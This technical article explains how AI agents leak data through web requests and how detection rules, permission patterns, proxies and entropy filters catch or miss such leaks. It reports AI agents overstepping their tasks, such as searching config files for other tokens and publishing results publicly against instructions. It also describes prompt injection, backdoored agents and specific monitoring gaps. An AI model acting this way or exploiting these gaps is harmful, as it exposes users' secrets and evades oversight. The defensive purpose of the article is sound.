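# Detecting data exfiltration through the network tools of AI agents

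## How a network request can carry data out

Data exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data to an outside party. Computer security teams have long watched company networks for stolen files and passwords, and AI agents are a new possible source of such leaks. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a browser or a function that fetches web pages. Many agents work with private material, such as source code, e-mail, customer records and the keys that unlock paid services. An agent that can look things up on the web can also send this material out, because every web request contains text that the sender chooses. Detection means distinguishing such a leak from ordinary traffic by examining the request itself, the command behind it, or what the agent was doing at the time.

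The problem is older than today's coding agents. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) described an early form in which an attacker could get ChatGPT to display an image from a server the attacker chose, with parts of the conversation included in the image's address. Loading the image sent the data to that server without the user having to click on anything.

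### What happens when an agent calls a tool

A language model produces text, and it can act only through an application that turns some of that text into operations. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, sets out the steps. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools with the arguments each accepts. When the model uses a tool, its answer includes a tool call, a structured block with the tool's name and arguments. The application extracts the arguments, performs the operation and sends the result back as the next message. The model then calls another tool or writes its final answer. "The model never runs anything on its own," Anthropic writes. This is convenient for a monitor, because ordinary code handles each tool call before it has any effect and can refuse to carry it out.

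Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and web fetch, on its own servers. These servers have usually sent the request and received the page before the developer's application receives any record of the call, so the developer can record the request but not stop it.

curl is a command-line program that sends requests to a web address and can upload files. An agent uses it through a shell tool, and the argument of the tool call is then a line of text: the word `curl`, an address, and perhaps some flags, which are options that change what the program does. The shell replaces any variables on the line with their values and starts curl. curl looks up the server's network address, opens a connection (nowadays usually an encrypted one), writes the request into it and prints whatever comes back. The application passes that output to the model. With the right flags, the agent can fill in nearly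 every part of a web request.

A web-fetch tool is much more limited. The model supplies an address, and the tool downloads the page, extracts its text and returns it. The agent can put data only in the address, but an address can hold a lot of data.

### The parts of a request

Take an agent that wants a page of documentation about uploading files. A browser's address bar would show the page's URL, or web address, like this:

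`docs.example.com/v2/uploads?lang=python&page=3`

The host, `docs.example.com`, identifies the server. The path, `/v2/uploads`, identifies something on that server, like a file in a folder. Everything after the question mark is the query string, a list of names and values that here specify the Python version and page 3. The full form also begins with a scheme, here `https`. The names of these parts come from *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)*, a specification by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

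If the agent gives this address to curl, the server receives something close to the following:

```
GET /v2/uploads?lang=python&page=3 HTTP/1.1
Host: docs.example.com
User-Agent: curl/8.5.0
Accept: */*
```

GET is the method, which specifies the kind of operation the client wants. The lines below it are headers, which describe the request or its sender. A request may also have a body after the headers, which normally holds form entries and uploaded files. Headers and bodies routinely carry private data for legitimate reasons. For instance, the sample commands in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* put the customer's secret API key (a long password that a program presents to a paid service) in a header and the customer's question in the body. Parameter is the general word for any part of a request that the sender can fill in, whether a command flag, the path, the query string, a header or a field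 in the body.

HTTP, the protocol of the web, classes GET as a "safe" method because the client asks to read and does not expect to change anything on the server. A GET request can still disclose data, because the server receives the query string. That string might be `page=3`, but it could also contain a password, which the server would probably keep. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request, so an attacker who runs the server can read the data in the log. The request is logged even if the page does not exist and the server returns "not found". The HTTP standard, in the copy that parlov publishes, contains a warning that a URL built from user input may hold sensitive data. Anthropic likewise tells customers that publishers may retain any parameters in a URL that Claude fetches.

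The IETF recommends that senders and recipients support URLs of at least 8,000 bytes. Anthropic's fetch tool rejects any URL longer than 250 characters, which is too short to carry a whole document in one request but long enough for several API keys.

Sorting requests by method, with GET as reading and POST, the usual method for submitting content, as sending, is hard to defend. The IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025) weakens the division further by proposing a method that carries its parameters in the body but still counts as safe (read-only). One of the IETF's reasons for the proposal is that systems log addresses more often than bodies.

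### Why an agent sends private data

The best-studied cause is prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. The material may be a web page, an e-mail, a comment in source code or a file name. In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and found at least one prompt-injection vulnerability in each. They could extract files from anywhere on the user's machine in four of the agents, without the user approving any step. In one demonstration, they extracted an API key from a shell configuration file, where developers commonly keep such keys. Another agent fetched web pages without ever asking for approval, so its fetch tool could send out anything the agent had read. The vendors fixed two of the fifteen flaws the researchers listed and classed some further reports as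 intended behaviour.

An agent can also leak data without an attacker, by exceeding its task on its own initiative. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several incidents from the company's internal log. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Another met an authentication error and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens that might work. A third wanted to share a script for debugging and prepared a command to post it to GitHub's snippet service. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager and says it is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. A filter that scans incoming text for planted instructions can't detect it, because no instructions were planted. Such a leak can be as permanent as one caused by an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon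 models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to the company's Slack channel but published them on a public GitHub page, where outsiders copied the method before OpenAI closed the page.

The rarest cause, as far as anyone knows, is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone secretly trains into a model and that stays dormant until a trigger appears in its input. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built a backdoored agent that sends out stored user data inside apparent search requests. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rates their experiment as strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but not that it is common. A backdoored agent still has to make a tool call to get the data out. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the developers of SilentCall, another backdoored agent, showed that monitoring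 tool calls in real time can catch it.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names the combination that makes prompt injection so damaging: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that reads hostile web pages but holds no secrets has nothing to leak, and one that holds secrets but cannot reach the network cannot send them out. If the agent reads only what its user wrote, an outsider has no way to give it instructions. When an agent has all three, an outsider can write an instruction, have the agent carry it out with the user's access, and collect the result.

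Willison attributes the danger to the fact that language models receive the user's request, the web page and the e-mail as a single sequence of text, and cannot reliably weigh an instruction by its source. He adds that there are almost limitless ways to send data out, since any tool that can make an HTTP request can be used, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link.

The tool that fetches a hostile page can also make the request that carries data out, so web access alone supplies two of the ingredients for exfiltration. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, counts the ordinary Claude chat assistant among the systems at risk because it has memories of past conversations and a fetch tool. Anthropic restricts which addresses that tool may visit, but Ayush Paul found a hole in the restriction.

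The trifecta is a model of theft by prompt injection, and it understates other risks. An overeager agent can leak data if it has only private data and a network connection. So can a backdoored agent, if an innocent question from its own user contains the trigger. Removing untrusted content would not stop either agent, which is one reason to monitor outgoing requests regardless of what the agent has read.

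The value of such monitoring is disputed. Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". Anthropic defends its own imperfect monitor on the grounds that many users would otherwise let the agent run with no checks at all. Both positions seem right for different cases. A monitor that misses one attack in twenty won't stop a determined attacker, who can reword an instruction as often as needed and has to succeed only once. But an agent that oversteps by accident is not usually trying to evade the monitor, so catching most attempts prevents most of the harm.

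### A running example

A small invented case will serve to compare detectors. A developer asks a coding agent to add file uploads to a program, using a fictional storage service called Larkbox. The agent has a shell with curl and a web-fetch tool. It does not know how Larkbox handles uploads, so it must fetch the documentation. The developer's Larkbox key is in a shell configuration file, which makes it available to every command as the variable `LARKBOX_KEY`. Its value is made up:

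`demo_7f3Qa9LmX2vT8sKdR4wZ1nBc`

That is a fixed prefix, `demo_`, followed by 24 random letters and digits. In the course of the job, the agent might send any of these requests:

| Request | Destination | What it carries | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation fetch | `docs.example.com` | Language and page number, in the query string | Harmless |
| Authorised call | `api.example.com`, Larkbox's own service | The key in a header, a test file in the body | Harmless |
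| Leak | `files.example.net`, a server unknown to the developer | The key, in the query string of a GET request | Exfiltration |

A good detector flags the leak and allows the other two requests. The authorised call contains the real secret but is fine, because Larkbox issued the key and expects to receive it. The leak looks like the documentation fetch, since both are GET requests with a short path and a couple of named values.

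The leak could happen because someone had planted instructions in a page that the agent took for documentation. Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports a very similar real demonstration. The firm PromptArmor used a poisoned integration guide to make the coding agent in Google's Antigravity collect credentials from a user's workspace and send them out by browsing to a malicious site. The leak could also happen without an attacker, if Larkbox rejected the key and the agent tried it on a website that offers to check keys.

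### Where a monitor can stand

A monitor can sit at several points between the model's output and the receiving server, and a leak looks different at each one.

| Monitoring point | What is visible | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed tool call | The command or address as the model wrote it, before anything runs | Values that the shell fills in later; the contents of files that the command only names |
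| Process log, the operating system's record of the programs it starts | curl and its final arguments, with variables already replaced | Requests that a program makes from within its own code; the contents of uploaded files |
| Decrypting proxy, a relay for all the agent's web traffic | The complete address, headers and body | What the user asked for and what the agent had read |
| Encrypted network traffic | The server's network address, usually its host name, the time and the amount of data | Path, query string, headers and body |

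The difference between the first two rows matters even for commands that aren't meant to hide anything. Anthropic's sample curl commands contain the name of a variable in place of the key, and the shell substitutes the key when the command runs. If the agent writes the authorised call in the same way, a monitor that searches the proposed command for `demo_7f3Q…` finds nothing, while the process log contains the full key. The proposed call is still the natural place to block a request, whereas a process log usually serves to reconstruct what has already happened.

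A proxy can give the fullest view of a request, but only if it decrypts the connection. An ordinary proxy passes the encrypted connection along and reveals little beyond the host name. To read the contents, a proxy has to end the encryption itself and start a new connection to the server, so the agent's machine must accept the proxy's certificate in place of the website's. Some programs reject that certificate. A company's proxy also never handles requests from a fetch tool that runs on the AI provider's servers, because those requests start outside the company's network.

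Lee and colleagues suggest checking each tool call on its way from the model to the agent, but they note that this may not work for agents that talk to their vendor's servers through a private protocol. Where calls can be intercepted, the monitor can also receive some of the conversation. Anthropic's monitor for its coding agent, Claude Code, receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The company removes tool results because hostile instructions arrive in them, and it removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. As a result, the monitor often cannot tell whether the agent found a value in a document or made it up.

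### Kinds of detection and their errors

Parameter-based detection examines the form of a request's parameters and uses no information about which data are sensitive. In the Larkbox example, such a detector might flag the leak because a query string on a supposed documentation site contains a long value that looks random. Content-based detection searches a request for known sensitive data or recognisable types of it, so it would look for the exact key, or for anything that starts with `demo_` and continues with 24 letters and digits. A match can be nearly conclusive, but someone must first specify what to look for. A content-based detector at the proxy would also find the key in the authorised call, so it would need another rule to let that call through.

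A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags, and its miss rate (also called the false negative rate) is the share of exfiltration attempts it lets through. One example is Anthropic's two-stage monitor, though it judges actions against the user's request and is not a parameter-based detector. The first stage, a quick filter instructed to block when in doubt, flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 1.8% of 1,000 artificial exfiltration attempts. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged. With both stages running, the false positive rate fell to 0.4% and the miss rate rose to 5.7%. The full monitor missed 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, which included dangerous actions other than leaks, so artificial attempts may well be easier to detect than real ones.

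Neither rate answers the question that matters most to the person who reads the alarms, namely how many of them are real. That share is the precision. It depends on the two error rates and also on how common exfiltration is in the traffic. If *p* is the share of requests that are real attempts, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

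Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is a real exfiltration attempt and that Anthropic's rates apply, so the detector misses 5.7% of attempts and flags 0.4% of harmless requests. Out of 100,000 requests, 10 are attempts, and the detector catches about nine of them. It also flags about 400 harmless requests, so its precision is 2.3%, or one real attempt in every 43 alarms. If one request in 100 were an attempt, the precision would be 70%, and on a benchmark in which half of the requests are attacks, it would be 99.6%.

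## Rules that read the command line

Security teams were writing rules to catch curl uploads before coding agents became common. These rules use the process log, which also records each program's parent (the program that started it). Software on each machine sends the log records to a central store. Each rule is a query that runs over the store every few minutes and raises an alarm for each match. Most are parameter-based, meaning they check only a command's flags and punctuation.

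### Elastic's rule for curl uploads

Elastic sells software for collecting and searching logs, and it publishes the text of its detection rules. Elastic's *Potential Data Exfiltration Through Curl* (2025) is a compact example. The version of 13 March 2026 raises an alarm when a process record from a Linux machine meets all of these conditions:

| Condition | What satisfies it |
|---|---|
| Program | A new process named `curl` |
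| Flag | `-T` or `--upload-file`, which upload a file, or `-F`, `--form`, `-d` or any flag beginning with `--data`, which fill in the body |
| Sign of a file | An `@` anywhere in the command (not needed with `-T` or `--upload-file`) |
| Web address | `http:`, `https:`, `ftp:` or `ftps:`, or a numerical network address |

The `@` is there to tell files apart from text typed into the command. Given `-d name=Ann`, curl sends the text `name=Ann`. If the value starts with `@`, curl treats the rest as a file name and sends what the file contains. The authorised call in the Larkbox example might look like this:

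```
curl -H "Authorization: Bearer $LARKBOX_KEY" \
     -F "file=@test.txt" https://api.example.com/v2/files
```

The rule raises an alarm because the program is curl, `-F` fills in a form, `@` marks the test file and the address begins with `https:`. However, the rule accepts any `@`, so it also matches a harmless command that uses `-d` to register `ann@example.com` for a newsletter.

Elastic runs the rule every five minutes, by which time a small upload has usually finished.

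### What widening the rule gained and cost

The first version, for release 8.16 of Elastic's software, was much narrower. It required a flag, a web address, and either an `@` followed by the path of a `.zip`, `.gz` or `.tgz` file or one of two rarer patterns for putting a file's contents into a form field. Elastic reasoned that thieves often compress what they have collected before they send it. An agent that leaks one configuration file has no need to compress it, so this version would usually miss the leak. Its list of flags included `-T`, but curl takes the file name after `-T` without an `@`, so even a compressed archive uploaded with `-T` normally did not match.

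The wider version catches both kinds of upload, but it also flags nearly every file that anyone uploads with curl. Elastic labels version 12 of the rule "Noise: High" and "Profile: Aggressive", although it describes such uploads as "highly abnormal and suspicious activity". That description may fit a server with a single job, but it doesn't fit a developer's laptop with an agent on it, where calling web services is part of the work.

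Between March and the end of July 2026, Elastic extended the rule to Windows and macOS and added many exceptions. Version 12 has nineteen exceptions for arguments alone. They cover requests to the machine itself, private networks, Elastic's own cloud services, and the usage statistics that Mozilla and the Homebrew package manager collect. The July text also exempted a few scripts in particular folders, such as one under `/home/oracle`. These exceptions look like responses to false alarms at individual customers. If so, they are more informative about ordinary traffic than the rule's official list of expected false positives, which consists of backups, software updates, internal transfers, developers' tests and scheduled jobs. That list comes from a guide that Elastic produced with generative AI and then reviewed. The guide still includes instructions to look for compressed files, although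 the rule no longer requires them.

Exceptions also let some real leaks through. The rule now skips any command with the word `Authorization` in an argument, presumably because a program that logs in to a service usually has a good reason to send it data. This exception removes the false alarm on the Larkbox call, but it applies to every destination, trusted or not. Another exception covers part of a public hosting service, where any customer can run a server.

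### Sigma, Splunk and Datadog

Sigma is an open format for detection rules, which teams translate into the query language of the product they use. *Suspicious Curl File Upload* (Bencherchali and Maurugeon, 2022) is a Sigma rule for Linux that matches any curl command with `-F`, `-T`, `-d` or their longer equivalents, unless the destination is the local machine. It doesn't require an `@` before a filename, so it flags typed text as well as files, despite its name. The only false positives it lists are "Scripts created by developers and admins", a description that fits much of what a coding agent writes.

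Splunk's *Windows Curl Upload to Remote Destination* matches much the same flags on Windows. It also checks the original name stored inside the program file, so it still detects a renamed copy of curl. Splunk ships the rule switched off and expects false positives mainly from source control applications.

Other rules reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence. *Linux Curl Upload File*, Haag's rule for Splunk's products, matches only commands that name one of the files where Amazon's cloud tools keep their credentials and settings. Haag suggests adding other important files to the list, or matching every use of `-F` and filtering out the harmless ones. The rule resembles content-based detection in that someone has to decide which files matter, but it checks only the file's name.

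*Potential Data Exfiltration Activity Via CommandLine Tools* (Bencherchali, 2022) matches Windows commands that make a web request and also contain a sign that someone has been preparing data or surveying the machine, such as `whoami` or `systeminfo`. Bencherchali rates a match as high severity and calls false positives "Unlikely". That seems fair for human intruders, who often have to find out what machine they are on. But an agent that sends out a key because it misjudged its task has no reason to run those programs first.

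At the other extreme, *Curl Usage on Linux* (Bencherchali, 2022) flags every start of curl. Bencherchali rates the rule as low severity and expects false positives from scripts and administrative work.

Datadog's *Exfiltration attempt via network utility* describes the same approach for curl and wget, a similar download program. It gives neither the query nor any expected false positives, and it leaves the hard part to the person who receives the alarm, who must identify the content and the destination and then "Determine if this activity is expected." Datadog may have withdrawn the rule, because the company's catalogue, *OOTB Rules*, does not include it under workload protection. In June 2026, Datadog replaced another rule, which flagged curl and wget requests for unusual addresses, with one that combines several signals. Datadog says the combination gives more reliable alarms, which suggests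 that a single odd command was weak evidence.

None of these authors gives a false positive rate, so a team has to measure its own.

### The rules applied to the Larkbox requests

Suppose the agent uses curl on a Linux machine to make all three requests from the running example, and writes the authorised call as shown above.

| Rule | Documentation fetch | Authorised call | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
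| Elastic, first version | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Elastic, March 2026 | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Elastic, version 12 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Bencherchali and Maurugeon, uploads | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Haag, Amazon credentials | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Bencherchali, every use of curl | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

The upload rules miss the leak because the agent writes the key into the address of a GET request, which needs no curl flag. The process log contains the whole key, from `demo_` onwards, but none of these rules searches an address for anything that resembles a key. Only the rule that flags everything flags the leak. The upload rules are meant to find file uploads, so this isn't a mistake, but a team that installs one should know that it doesn't detect data in the address of an ordinary fetch.

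Each record in the log names the parent process, so a team can separate an agent's commands from a person's. Elastic has a rule that picks out security alerts on AI coding tools and the programs they start. Another Elastic rule, *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity*, lists names such as `claude`, `cursor` and `codex`, and raises an alarm when a process started by one of them encodes or compresses data and then contacts an outside address within 30 seconds. The same process has to do both, so the rule is better at catching a Python script that packs and sends data than a compression program followed by a separate curl command. Elastic states that legitimate AI workflows rarely encode data before sending it, but its list of false positives includes developers who encode files before uploading training data.

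Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* detects AI tools on macOS that contact unfamiliar domains, regardless of flags. Elastic rates the rule's noise as medium and puts it in the recommended profile, so it evidently expects fewer useless alarms from unfamiliar domains than from upload flags.

### Why the command is not the request

Even with a complete list of flags, a rule can check only the command, which may not show what the request contains. The shell replaces variables such as `$LARKBOX_KEY` with their values before curl starts, and file contents appear in neither the proposed command nor the log. For example, the log shows that curl sent `test.txt`, but that file could hold two lines of sample text or a customer list.

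Environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from its parent process, can also change the route. curl reads proxy settings from them, so a request can travel through another server without any change to the command. Elastic notes that its software does not record environment variables by default. The setup instructions for the first version of the curl rule include a step to record three proxy variables, but the query does not use them. The address in the command may also not be the final one, because a server can reply with a redirect to another address. If the command allows curl to follow redirects, curl makes a second request that the process log does not show.

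Scripts hide more from these rules. An agent often writes a short program and then runs it, and the log may record only `python` and a file name. If the script starts curl, a new record appears with curl's arguments, but if it sends the request from its own code, there is no curl process for a rule to match. The script may also come from a software package, which can include one that runs during installation. sisaku-security's *Case 12*, part of the documentation for a tool that checks automated build instructions, puts network exfiltration outside the tool's scope because the network calls are in the package's script, not in the instructions that install the package. When an agent runs an ordinary installation command, the command line doesn't show those calls either.

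Rules written for one program also have to be rewritten for another. wget has its own flags for sending data, so Elastic maintains a separate rule for it, *Potential Data Exfiltration Through Wget*. Besides matching those flags, the rule matches commands that read or encode data and mention a sensitive location, such as the folder for login keys. Python, Git and cloud providers' command-line tools can also send data, and each would need its own rules. Their ordinary use is also harder to tell from a leak, since sending data is much of what Git and the cloud tools are for.

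### Approving commands by name or pattern

Coding agents also match command text, but they do it before the command runs, when a match can still stop it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes three kinds of rule for Claude Code. An allow rule lets a command run without a question, an ask rule makes Claude Code consult the user, and a deny rule blocks the command. Deny rules come first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A team therefore can't deny curl in general and allow it for one website. In the current version's Manual mode, Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. Anthropic does not include curl in that set, so the first curl command normally brings up a question. The user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule for later sessions. (In auto mode, a model reviews commands in the user's place.)

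OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, compares the beginning of a command with an approved prefix, and the two must match exactly. In an example from OpenAI, a rule fails to match a GitHub command because an option stands between two of the expected words. When a user approves a command in the terminal interface, Codex saves the approval and doesn't ask again in later runs. Codex may also suggest a prefix, which OpenAI advises users to review carefully. A rule can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. If several rules match, the strictest applies, according to *Codex CLI Smart Approvals* (Vaughan, 2026). Cursor, another coding agent, uses similar rules. In documentation reproduced by Tech Dev Notes (2026), a rule can name a program alone or use a pattern such as `curl:*` to cover its arguments as well.

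A rule that approves curl by name approves whatever curl sends. *Stop asking me* (2026) includes a developer's own list of allowed commands for Claude Code, which contains `Bash(curl:*)` (Bash is the shell) along with Git, Python and a few harmless utilities such as `ls`. With that entry, Claude Code would run all three Larkbox requests without asking. A rule that denies curl by name would block all three, including the two that the developer needs.

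Anthropic describes patterns that allow curl only for certain addresses as fragile. In its example, a rule meant to restrict curl to GitHub fails to match if an option comes before the address, if the command uses `https` where the rule has `http`, or if a variable holds the address. A failed match is safe with an allow rule, because the user just gets an unnecessary question, but with a deny rule the command may run. Allow rules can also match too much. The `*` at the end of a pattern stands for any text, so a rule that approves an address followed by `*` also approves upload flags after that address.

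Anthropic has fixed some of the simpler gaps. Claude Code splits a line of chained commands and requires each one to be allowed, and it checks the command inside certain wrapper programs, such as `timeout`. It also asks for approval of any command longer than 10,000 characters, which is more than it can analyse. Still, Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". An agent can start the same program another way, for instance by its full path.

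Anthropic recommends denying curl and wget, letting the agent use its web-fetch tool for named domains, and adding a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. The fetch tool's permission rules check only the host name, so they don't limit what the agent writes in the rest of an approved address. The sandbox matters because programs other than curl and wget can also reach the network. In discussing files, *claude code permissions sandboxing*, a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, explains that Claude Code checks permission rules before a tool runs, whereas the operating system applies the sandbox's limits to every program the command starts, whatever the command's text. For an employer worried about leaks, the sandbox is the stronger control, and command patterns are mainly useful for reducing the number of permission prompts.

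### Link previews in chat applications

Some requests involve no command, because another application makes them in response to what the agent wrote. Chat applications such as Slack and Discord fetch any link in a message to show a preview with a title and a picture. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks and what to do* (Willison, 2024) describes this as another way for prompt injection to get data out. An attacker's hidden instructions can lead a chatbot to post a link to the attacker's server, with private data in the address. When the chat application fetches the link, it sends the data to the attacker. The ChatGPT image leak of 2023 worked in much the same way, except that the user's browser made the request.

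PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* applies the point to agents that people talk to through a messaging app. Data would normally leave only after the user clicked the link, but link previews trigger the request as soon as the agent replies. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, one such agent, was exposed in its default configuration with Telegram. The firm set up a website that logs the data in preview requests, and an example entry contains a name and an API key.

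A process rule on the agent's machine can't catch data leaked through a link preview, because no curl process starts there. The chat company's preview fetcher sends the request to the attacker's server, so the agent's network log shows only a connection to the chat service. Permission rules for shell commands don't apply either, since the agent has only written a reply. A monitor could still catch the leak by checking links in outgoing messages as if they were requests.

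Turning previews off is simpler. According to Willison, the security researcher Johann Rehberger noted that an application posting to Slack can do this for its own messages with two settings. OpenClaw has a similar setting for Telegram, and PromptArmor reports that the data no longer reached the test site once previews were off. However, the user can still click on a malicious link in the message.

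## Tests on the names and values of parameters

The upload rules miss the Larkbox leak because they check curl's flags, while the key is in the URL. A filter in the fetch tool or in a decrypting proxy can split the URL into its path, query parameter names and parameter values, then look for suspicious words, unusual length or values that appear random.

### Keywords

A keyword test flags a request if its URL contains a word from a list. Web developers tend to give parameters plain names, so a query string containing `password=` probably carries a password. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a study of leaks from agents, used a short list: `api_key`, `api-key`, `apikey`, `secret`, `password`, `token`, `auth`, `credential` and `key=sk-`. The `sk-` in the last item is a common prefix for API keys.

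A simple keyword test matches these strings anywhere, even inside longer words. A library search with `author=Orwell` raises a false alarm because `author` contains `auth`. Searches for `tokenizer`, a component that developers of language models often look up, match `token`, and a documentation page at `/v2/authentication` matches `auth`. Requiring whole words would remove the alarm on `author`, but it would also miss run-together names such as `authkey`. The test misses the Larkbox leak if the parameter is called `key`, because neither `key=demo_` nor the rest of the address contains a listed string.

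Longer lists match a lot of ordinary traffic. Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Spill*, searched six million public URLs for leaked data. After discarding style sheets, fonts and most images, they compared the paths, names and values of 4.98 million URLs with 302 strings, which ranged from `token` and `session` to `invoice`, `booking` and `tracking`. About 2.1 million (42%) matched. An agent's traffic would give a different figure, since the researchers had collected some of the URLs by searching for keywords and for sites that handle payments or logins. Still, an alarm for every URL containing `tracking` would produce too many alerts for anyone to read. The researchers used the list only to choose which pages to examine further, and it seems adequate for that.

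### Length

Putting a stolen document in a URL makes the URL long, so a filter can also flag long URLs. Ramadan and colleagues kept URLs with more than 150 characters, at least four levels of folders, five or more parameters, or field names longer than seven characters. They checked samples by hand and found leaks in 92 of 100 URLs they had kept and 7 of 100 they had not.

That would be an excellent result for such crude tests, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Of the 149,450 live pages that reached the final stage, the system classed only 12,331 (8%) as potential leaks. Either the manual check used a looser standard for what counts as a leak or its sample was unusual.

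Length is a poor test for leaked keys. The complete address in the Larkbox leak has about 65 characters, fewer than many ordinary search links. A length limit is more likely to catch an attempt to send a whole file.

### Entropy

Service providers usually generate keys at random, and random strings look different from words. Entropy, a measure introduced by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is the usual way to put a number on the difference. For each distinct character in a value, let *p* be its share of all the characters. Then

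*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where the sum runs over the distinct characters and *H* is in bits per character. A value that repeats one character scores 0. If all *n* characters differ, the score is log₂ *n*, the highest possible for that length.

Lan and colleagues give `SECRET_API_KEY_12345` as a sample key. Its Shannon entropy is 3.85 bits per character. E and the underscore each occur three times in the 20 characters, so each has *p* = 3/20 and contributes 0.41 bits, or 0.82 together. The other 14 characters occur once each, so each has *p* = 1/20 and contributes (1/20) × log₂ 20, or 0.216 bits, which makes 3.03 together.

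The entropy filter in *Silent Egress* blocks any URL with a parameter value that is longer than ten characters and has an entropy above 4.0. The sample key passes because its entropy is not above 4.0. The keyword filter catches the key if the filter ignores case, because the key contains both `SECRET` and `API_KEY`.

A value needs at least 17 distinct characters to score above 4.0, because log₂ 16 is exactly 4. A value of 11 to 16 characters therefore can't score above 4.0, so the filter's condition on length has no effect. A hexadecimal string can't score above 4.0 either, however long and unguessable it is, because it uses only 16 distinct characters (the ten digits and the letters a to f). Lan and colleagues put typical API keys at 4.5 to 5.5 bits, but a score of 5.5 requires at least 46 distinct characters, so only long keys can come near the top of that range.

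The scores of a few other values show how the threshold works in practice.

| Value | Characters | Distinct characters | Bits per character | Above 3.5? | Above 4.0? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `demo_7f3Qa9LmX2vT8sKdR4wZ1nBc` | 29 | 27 | 4.72 | Yes | Yes |
| `abcdefghijklmnopqrstuvwxyz` | 26 | 26 | 4.70 | Yes | Yes |
| A 32-digit hexadecimal key, each digit twice | 32 | 16 | 4.00 | Yes | No |
| `SECRET_API_KEY_12345` | 20 | 16 | 3.85 | Yes | No |
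| `how+to+upload+files+in+python` | 29 | 16 | 3.77 | Yes | No |
| `Why+does+curl+return+error+413+when+I+upload+a+large+video+file` | 63 | 25 | 4.09 | Yes | Yes |

The filter catches the Larkbox leak, but the alphabet scores almost as high as the random key because the formula doesn't depend on the order of the characters. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) describes the same mistake in a source code scanner, whose entropy rule flagged a constant that only listed the characters allowed in a URL.

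The question about curl exceeds the threshold because it is long. Long text uses many different characters, which raises its score even when every word is ordinary. An agent that types full questions into a search engine will therefore trigger the filter fairly often. Stolen data in plain language scores about the same, so a short private sentence passes and a long one may not. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* describes a leak called SearchLeak, which sent data as plain text inside a URL that was itself a parameter of a request to Bing. The article advises defenders to decode such nested URLs and check their destinations instead of relying on random-looking strings to reveal a leak.

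### Adjusting the entropy test

A lower threshold catches more keys but also flags more harmless values. *SecretSifter* (2026) presents a scanner for live web traffic with a default threshold of 3.5 bits, which is low enough to flag the sample key and most hexadecimal keys, but also the search phrase about Python. To limit false alarms, the scanner suppresses several kinds of harmless value, including hexadecimal strings with no sign of cryptography around them. That exception must also let some real hexadecimal keys through.

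The threshold can also vary by type of value. *TENET* (2026), a study of the small apps that run inside the Telegram messenger, uses a threshold of 0.65 for keys and login tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the scale divides each score by the maximum for the character set, 0.65 corresponds to 3.9 bits for base64, a common way of writing data with 64 characters, and 2.6 bits for hexadecimal strings, so a hexadecimal key can reach the threshold. On 100 real secrets and 100 harmless strings from app storage, the threshold kept 98% of the secrets and rejected 91% of the harmless strings. But *TENET* bases its thresholds on the same 200 values, so these rates are probably optimistic. App storage also may not resemble an agent's requests.

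The name of a parameter can also help interpret its value. According to *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), testing for entropy alone produces many false alarms in the compressed JavaScript that websites send to browsers, because file names, embedded images and library code contain random-looking strings. A random-looking value is much more likely to be a credential if its name is `apiKey` or `clientSecret`. Requiring both a random-looking value and a name like these reduces false alarms, but it again misses the Larkbox key if the key is sent under an unremarkable name, which an attacker can specify in the hidden instructions.

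Counting tokens, the fragments into which language models divide text, may be a better test of randomness than entropy. Random strings need more tokens than common words do. Betterleaks, a scanner by the creator of the popular tool Gitleaks, uses this test. AppSec Santa reports that it found 98.6% of the secrets in a collection called CredData, compared with 70.4% for entropy, but the figures come from the tool's author. The false positive rate also matters, since a filter that flagged every string would find 100% of the secrets.

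### The *Silent Egress* experiment

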